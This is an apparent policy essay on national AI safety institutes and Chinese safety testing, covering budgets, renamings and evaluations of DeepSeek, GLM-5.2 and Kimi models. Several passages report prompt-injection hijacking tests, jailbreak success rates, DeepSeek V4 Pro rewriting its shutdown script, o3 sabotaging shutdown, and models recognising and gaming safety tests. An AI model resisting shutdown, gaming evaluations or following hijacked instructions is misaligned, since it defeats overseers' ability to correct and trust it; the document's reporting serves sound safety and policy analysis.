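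OpenAI and Anthropic promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits, which let it use their models without paying. At face value, this is more than the institute's entire increase. The credits probably cost the companies much less, because they can value them at the prices they charge. If it costs a company 40p to provide what it sells for £1, then £200 million of credits costs £80 million, and less if the laboratory doesn't use them all. The credits go to the laboratory, not the institute, so they don't pay the people who test the companies' models, but the government will still owe a favour to two companies it may one day want to regulate.

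Britain spends far more on acquiring AI than on studying its risks. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* covers a plan worth £1.1 billion, about nine times the institute's new funding. *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* (Learmouth, 2026) reports that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, committed £500 million to AI start-ups in March 2026. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported earlier plans to spend up to £250 million on computing power and £137 million on AI for science. HM Treasury announced another fund in August in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Some of these sums may overlap, so adding them up would not give a reliable total.

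Britain's AI safety effort is small compared with its spending on capability, but large by international standards. The government's priorities are fairly clear from the title of a March press release, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, in which Reeves aimed for the fastest adoption of AI in the G7. The institute's £120 million is about 11 percent of the sovereignty plan, whereas the EU's contracts for testing models came to less than a thousandth of the public money on offer for its gigafactories.

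### How far other countries followed

The United States announced its own institute six days after Sunak announced Britain's, and others followed over the next two years. The table gives a rough idea of their size. Its figures come from different years, mostly 2024 and 2025, and some cover more than safety.

| Country | Began | Money or staff | How the government set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | About £66m a year before the latest increase; over 100 technical staff | New body that grew out of the taskforce |
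| Japan | February 2024 | About 30 staff in 2025; long-term goal of about 200 | New body inside a state IT agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50m grant, dating from 2022 | New role for an existing university centre |
| European Union | May 2024 | €46.5m to start; about 125 staff in 2025 | AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50m over five years | New body that works with existing research organisations |
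| South Korea | November 2024 | Plan for about 30 staff | New centre inside a state research institute |
| India | January 2025 | 205m rupees (about $2.4m) for all "safe and trusted" AI work | Network of universities and other partners |
| France | January 2025 | Staff of existing agencies | Partnership of four public bodies |
| Australia | Early 2026 | A$29.9m | New body inside the industry department |

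Most of these governments copied Britain's idea without matching its budget. Canada's C$50 million comes to about £5 million a year. India's allocation is 0.2 percent of the budget for its national AI programme, which spends most of its money on computing, companies and training. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that the EU took its €46.5 million from existing budgets. Singapore's grant predated its institute by two years. The EU, Singapore and France gave a new title to people or money they already had, so they added few new resources.

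Japan comes closest to matching the British institute. In December 2025 its government adopted an AI plan under which Japan's own institute would double its staff and eventually grow to about 200 people, roughly as many as the British institute employs. Basing the target on another country's institute suggests that Japan is at least comparing itself with Britain. It is unclear whether Japan will reach the target, and alarm about AI that year could have led it to hire more people anyway.

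CFG saw rivalry in the early months too, and wrote that each country's desire to shape international rules had produced "positive competitive dynamics". It also compared how quickly the institutes hired. Britain's had recruited several well-known researchers by the time it published a progress report after 81 days, while the EU's AI Office still had no head of its safety unit after 104 days. But when CFG asked AI companies why they worked with the British institute, some said that it did the best work, and that this mattered more than its being first. If that is right, good staff help an institute get access to models, which then helps it recruit more good staff.

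In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that only Britain and the United States had access to frontier models before release, according to IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing ‘rogue AI’ concerns*. If that is true, a third country could spend £66 million a year on testers who had no unreleased models to test, which helps explain why other countries haven't built institutes as large as Britain's. They can also read much of what the British institute publishes for free. Safety knowledge is a shared good, and as economists would expect, most governments have paid for a small share and used the rest.

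### A network changes its name

The institutes also divided some of the work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, and in November the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

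Members began to run joint tests, in which several institutes put the same questions to the same model and compare their methods. In 2025 Britain led tests of AI agents' hacking ability, and Singapore led work on how models behave in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and a Korean or Kenyan tester is more likely to notice than one who speaks only English. For a small institute, language testing is a better use of money than repeating what the British one does.

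In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes" from the name, and Britain became its coordinator. By then the American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name, and without the United States the network would have lost the country where most frontier developers are based. A government can support the new name without agreeing that AI is especially dangerous.

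The change is a setback for anyone hoping for competition on safety, since a country can now be a leading member by measuring capability alone. But competing on safety also requires agreed measurements. Two countries that get the same result from the same test can argue about what to do next without disputing the facts. As coordinator, Britain has more influence over those measurements than its share of the world's AI industry would give it.

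### The letter of 29 November 2026

At the end of November 2026, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July. He asked them to publish the letter, and they did so the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, partly because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" the available defences "will be adequate" for much more capable systems.

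The letter also summarised the institute's measurements. The length of the hacking tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). An eight-month doubling time means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and a five-month one about 5.3 times. The strongest models since then have improved faster still.

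The institute's letter said that existing safety techniques might not be enough, which an institute mainly interested in making its own government look good would have been unlikely to write. The letter still brought Britain attention. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) reported on it in Denmark, noting that Britain had regulated AI more lightly than the rest of Europe. Its headline described the letter's writers as the people who know most about AI safety in the world. A safety contest would need this sort of prestige, and the institute earned it with expertise built over three years.

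Burnham presented the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November, a few days after a cyberattack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

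He also wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four principles for it:

- people can control AI, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

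The G20 is a promising place to try. It includes China, which the institutes' network does not, and its presidency rotates, so no single country would be in charge of the project as the United States was of the nuclear security summits under Obama. But outsiders could verify only some of these principles. Inspectors could check whether a developer had let independent experts test a model before its release, but not whether people will be able to control the models of 2028. The compact would be stronger if each government also brought a "house gift", a commitment of its own that outsiders could check, such as a number of full-time testers or a law that requires incident reports.

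Time is another difficulty, because G20 leaders will not meet under British leadership until November 2027. If the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will be about five times as long by then. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for that summit, and the institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

### Influence without power

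The institute can't order a company to delay a model or hand one over. In 2024 MPs reported that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at Bletchley Park (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Access has since improved but remains voluntary. The institute's director said in March 2025 that developers cooperated because they wanted to know about dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is ‘more disruptive’*). That motive is strongest when a test is cheap and the result can stay private, and weakest when the result might prevent a profitable launch.

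In 2025 ministers resisted calls to give the institute legal powers. Feryal Clark told the Commons in July that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records Baroness Lloyd giving the Lords much the same answer in October. This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software but not a model that could attack computers anywhere, because the damage may already have happened by the time people are using it.

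The government's position has begun to change. In August 2026, after incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Narayan said he would consider making pre-release tests compulsory. In an October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he went further and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws against child labour had failed because the state could not enforce them.

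The comparison is good, but it weakens his argument. The inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's permission and punish the owner for breaking the law. The institute has neither power, although it has many more experts than the inspectorate had.

If the institute had the power to block companies' products, they may speak to it less freely, and CFG warned in 2024 that binding rules could damage its relationships with them. The magazine feature *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason not to upset them, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that affects its work. In September 2026, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

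Britain's market is also much smaller than the EU's. If a British law delayed a model for three months, its developer might launch it elsewhere first, and attackers could then use it against British users who could not yet use it to defend themselves. A law would be most useful for guaranteeing access to models and requiring companies to report incidents, since neither depends much on the size of the market. The institute would probably need to persuade a larger government to stop a dangerous release. The European Commission can already restrict the sale of a model but has few people who can evaluate one, so it should be among the first to accept Burnham's offer.

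## The American institute and its changing task

Most frontier developers are American, so the United States is better placed than Britain to stop a dangerous release. But the American testing body is much smaller than Britain's and has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation.

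By October 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted the term, though some experts call it more aspirational than accurate.

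| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Stated task | Advance the science of AI safety, test models, write guidelines | Act as industry's main contact for testing, compare American and "adversary" AI, support American leadership | Evaluate advanced models for safety and capability |
| Yearly budget | Up to $10m in 2024 | Up to $10m in 2026 | $10m |
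| Head | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | In 2026, Collin Burns for four days, then Chris Fall for three months | NIST's director, as acting head |
| Main publications | Draft guidelines on misuse; tests of American models with Britain | Evaluations of Chinese models; guidance on testing and on monitoring models in use | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities, and on handling incidents in training and testing |

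ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the centre "tiny" and puts its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Institute for Progress had given a slightly higher operating budget of $15 million. Either way, the first $10 million was probably new money, since the government had no such institute before 2023, but neither change of name added much.

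Much of the institute's work continued. In 2024 it set up a taskforce to test AI for national security risks, with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. The centre also kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, its joint tests with Britain and its research on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. The institute had also used the language of rivalry under Biden, when it promised that the taskforce would strengthen "American leadership in AI innovation".

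### Testing DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

What the centre published changed most. In late 2024, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart had reported on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since June 2025, the centre's full public evaluations all seem to have focused on Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to study Chinese models, including how far they repeat the Communist Party's views.

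The first of these evaluations, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow a hijacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Announcing the results, Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

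CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a better idea of the centre's methods. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The assessment covers the model's capability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards against misuse.

For the hijacking test, the centre hid malicious instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and task. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The centre then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models.

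The safeguards results were worse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when testers tried the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But when testers gave it ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, without stating any bad intent, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models.

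These are real safety findings, but the comparison was not quite equal. The centre tested the American models with all the protections their developers provide to the public, including separate filters that block dangerous requests. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service. This is a reasonable way to judge the risk from criminals, who can download the model and avoid such filters. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference for a business choosing between Z.ai's service and OpenAI's, and the centre acknowledges that testing the online service might give different results.

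### Safety findings and a capability scoreboard

The centre has published results that favour Chinese models, which suggests that it isn't only trying to advertise American products. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack and was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found that the model was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The centre had committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

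But that evaluation did not test safeguards at all. Its main finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in capability. To estimate the gap, the centre used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

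p = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The centre chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, then rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. DeepSeek's own tests had put its model only about two months behind.

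An independent check on a company's claims is useful. But a lead measured in months compares countries' AI on capability rather than safety, and it could encourage Washington to speed up when the gap narrows.

The centre has also tested models for Communist Party views. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models. This bias matters to people who rely on the models' answers, but it has little to do with preventing accidents. The centre has since stopped publishing such findings. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick in an August 2026 letter whether the centre would test for propaganda in future.

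So the evaluations both measured safety and promoted American products. The promotion came less from the methods than from Lutnick's presentation and the choice of models. If the centre gave an American model the same full public examination, foreign buyers would have more reason to believe its findings about Chinese models.

### The halt to public reports

In spring 2026 the administration became more interested in testing because the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes the White House reconsidering safety measures it had once dismissed. On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from an approach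 that put beating China ahead of guardrails. The department soon deleted the details from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that lets companies give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. Some officials thought this duplicated the centre's work. CISA was also an odd choice for a new job because the administration had cut its staff by a third, as the Brennan Center points out.

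A week later Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which linked the decision to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

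There is a good case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, and companies may share more with testers who don't publish. But Britain's institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra without explaining how to repeat the attack, so Americans could learn more about what an American model can do from the British government than from their own.

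The centre paused some of its publishing but continued to report on Chinese models, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The centre published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and six days later the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on a model from China's Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to hack. NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3 and the new draft guidance under the CAISSI name.

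Outsiders can still tell real safety work from other work relabelled as safety in those reports, because the centre explains its tests and gives its scores. They can't do this for the classified tests of American models. In September the government agreed to give documents on its voluntary testing framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them. It then withheld key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The centre still does some safety work, although the government has taken the word "safety" out of its name.

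### Moving closer to the White House

The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

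In late September Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's. On 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (*Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, CBS News, 2026). The same month he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate federal efforts to maintain American leadership. The White House says Trump has also asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

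Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) then relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to government decision-making on AI.

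On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that a centre closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money.

Both could be right. An unwelcome test result is more likely to stop a release if the president's advisers read it, and Britain's institute benefited a good deal from Rishi Sunak's attention. But Britain's institute also publishes, so a prime minister who ignored its warnings would have to explain why. If the American centre reports informally and in private, officials can ignore it without political consequences.

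### What Congress might protect

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody knew how much the centre needed. The Institute for Progress had put the figure at $84 million or more. Authorisation doesn't provide the money, which Congress must approve separately each year.

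The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers $81 billion of spending. It supports NIST's research on AI, alongside work on quantum computing and weather, as a way to make America more competitive. At its current size, the centre would receive about $1 of every $8,000 in the bill.

Members of both parties defend the centre by appealing to rivalry with China. The day after the House committee's vote, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported halt. Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that its reports strengthen American research and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna also appealed to this rivalry when he complained about missing propaganda tests.

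### Whether rivalry protected the work

The best argument for the competitive framing is that the institute still exists. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and his officials disliked the language of AI safety. They could easily have closed an institute that had "safety" in its name and no law protecting it. Framed as a contributor to American leadership, it kept testing models for hacking and biological risks, and it gained defenders who might never have supported an AI safety institute.

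The best argument against it is that rivalry changes who benefits from the work. Safety research benefits everyone only if the findings are shared. Once officials see knowledge of what AI can do as a national advantage and American models as competing for the country, they have a reason to classify that knowledge and not to publish those models' faults. The centre can then go on finding dangers while customers, researchers and other governments learn mostly about the dangers of Chinese AI.

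The second argument seems stronger, because the framing saved the institute but did little for its budget, its directors or its freedom to publish. The government's interest in testing also revived in 2026 because of fear of Mythos, which an American company had built, rather than because of rivalry. A law would offer better protection than rivalry or fear, particularly if it required the centre to publish the same tests of American models as of Chinese ones, with dangerous details removed.

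Chinese developers have shown little sign of trying to match American safety results. Z.ai published its own coding scores for GLM-5.2 but none for hacking, hijacking or safeguards. The model resisted hijacking far better than DeepSeek's had nine months earlier, but a different company made it and the tests had changed, so the centre's criticism of DeepSeek may not have contributed to the better result.

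The capability race has continued. An earlier draft of the June order reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release, but the final version allows only 30. The review is also voluntary, so a company in a hurry can skip it.

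## Safety testing and rules in China

While the American centre was publishing safety results for Chinese models, the companies that built them were publishing very few of their own. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, checked 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) names the developers as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, and the remaining 13 had something vaguer than a test result.

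The sample contains no American or European companies, so it can't show that Chinese ones are unusually secretive. The nine companies made 857 releases, about 95 each, so many were presumably minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of 30 AI agents from around the world came with no internal safety results. Of the five Chinese agents, only one had a published safety framework or compliance standard. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral.

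Chinese companies that publish no safety results may still have tested their models. Since August 2023, companies have needed to pass a government security assessment before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, they must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Companies send the results to regulators. Neither Britain nor the United States requires any test before release, so China is stricter on this point. But many of the 31 risks are political, the first being incitement to subvert the state, and a chatbot could pass the tests and still be very good at hacking.

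### What four companies did

In autumn 2026 several of these companies became more open or more careful. On 4 November Tencent (2026) launched its Hy4 model and promised to publish the weights and system cards within days. The system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, is 81 pages long. It includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. According to Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers.

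Hy4 would fail SemiAnalysis's stricter test because the card came after the launch. For an open-weight model, though, the date people can download it matters more, because a company can't recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw an online service. Hy4 became available to download on 20 November (TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026)).

Limiting training data is a sensible precaution for such a model, because users can strip out ordinary safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues, some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, removed text about biological threats from the training data of a fairly small model. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, but it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Hacking knowledge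 is probably harder to remove, because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison (2026) tried on 23 October. Three months earlier, the British and American institutes had reported that its predecessor, Kimi K3, tried to hack despite its safeguards. Moonshot may have been responding to that finding. Of the four changes, this one is the hardest to dismiss as relabelling, because it made the model less useful to customers who defend networks. The institutes could check whether the new model is worse at hacking by running The Last Ones again.

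Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, carried out security reviews of GLM 5.3 and then released its weights in stages. Staging gives a company time to find problems before the step it can't reverse. It also lets a company look careful without giving up much, and outsiders can judge Zhipu's approach only if they know what result would have made it stop. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed, which also protects its sales.

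### The audit DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, to examine the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek had released on 13 August. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance, Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, although an auditor that hopes for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

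The tests covered hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They were black-box tests, in which testers send a model prompts and study its responses without looking inside it. Concordia rated V4 Pro's dangerous abilities below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026). This is reassuring for now, but it mainly shows that V4 Pro is weaker than its rivals, and it will no longer hold when DeepSeek catches up. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in biology, where the models that looked safest were usually the least capable.

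The results on loss of control were mixed. Concordia found that the model had a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive people and was substantially safer than the April version (Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026)). But in tests without added guardrails, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases (Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026)). Concordia stressed that this happened in scripted tests, not in real use. American models have done the same. In 2025, the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged its own shutdown script.

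The 40 percent figure could be too high or too low, because V4 Pro can sometimes tell that a scenario is invented. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, or it may behave badly because it treats the scenario as a story. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

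Concordia published its assessment in late November, more than three months after the model became available to download and too late to affect the decision to release it. Open weights also limit the value of the improvements. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that people can bypass V4 Pro's safeguards, and someone with enough technical skill could remove them altogether. DeepSeek has still made considerable progress since V3.2, an earlier model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for not disclosing whether it had tested that model at all.

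### Framework 3.0 and a law that keeps slipping

The Chinese government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. This policy document lists risks and recommends precautions, but companies can't be fined for ignoring it. Thorbecke writes that the new version explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. But the first version, published in September 2024, well before the incidents of 2026, already warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people.

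They have also announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI, which could make some of this advice legally binding. The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. Until a draft appears, nobody can tell whether the law would require companies to test for loss of control or mainly extend the existing rules on content.

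The existing rules do have some value for safety. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), binding requirements to label AI content and report incidents give Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some measures. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that regulators still focus mainly on information security and content, and that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance duty rather than a research priority. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the safety benchmark the authorities began building in July is meant to address problems such as leaked data and false answers.

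State testers have also looked at more serious dangers, but have told the public little. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low-risk and nine as medium-risk, which presumably leaves two as high-risk. According to the newsletter ChinAI, most of the academy's reported results are anonymous. Euro NCAP's crash rating could end the Rover 100 because it named the car, but anonymous ratings don't help Chinese businesses choose between models or reward companies that score well.

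### More papers, but no budget

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Like the institutes in India and France, it is a network of existing institutions, and its creation may not have brought any new money.

Some Chinese research institutions do substantial safety testing. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages, and its findings closely resembled those of Western laboratories, according to the newsletter Import AI. Thorbecke also describes a Shanghai lab linked to Fudan University that more recently tested five open-weight models and found early forms of the abilities that could let a model escape human control.

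Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is a rise of nearly 60 percent in ten months, but two months of data are weak evidence of a trend, and Chinese AI research as a whole has also been growing.

Nobody has published a total for Chinese safety spending, public or private, so there is no baseline for judging whether any of it is additional. Some of the change could also be companies starting to publish tests they already ran, since SemiAnalysis accepts that they may have been testing in private. Figures for capability are much easier to find. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in 2025, and DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 (Peng (2026), in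 *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). If DeepSeek spent a thousandth of that on safety testing, it would be spending more than the American government's testing centre gets in a year.

### Why Chinese companies changed

At least four things could explain what the companies did: rivalry with the United States, the Communist Party's wish for control, sales abroad, and alarm at recent incidents.

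Alarm about AI hacking would explain why Tencent and Moonshot limited their models' hacking abilities when they did. Claude Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 how well a model could hack, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic then broke into other organisations' systems. Both Chinese companies had introduced their limits within months. If they had mainly wanted to please censors, they would probably not have started with hacking.

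The Communist Party's wish for control explains the state's rules better than it explains the companies' reports. Since 2023, China has required companies to send test results to its officials, which a government needs if it wants control. But control does not require DeepSeek to tell foreigners, in English, that its model sometimes resists being switched off.

Sales abroad may be a stronger reason for safety testing than they first appear. Concordia called its work on DeepSeek's V4 Pro a "systemic risk assessment", and systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice names four such risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concordia's five areas are almost the same, except that they separate chemical from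 biological risks and leave out nuclear ones. DeepSeek also released V4 Pro 11 days after the European Commission's new powers over such models took effect. This looks like a Brussels effect, in which EU rules influence companies elsewhere, even though DeepSeek never signed the code. But Concordia may simply have found Europe's categories convenient. Zhipu also has investors to reassure, since it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January.

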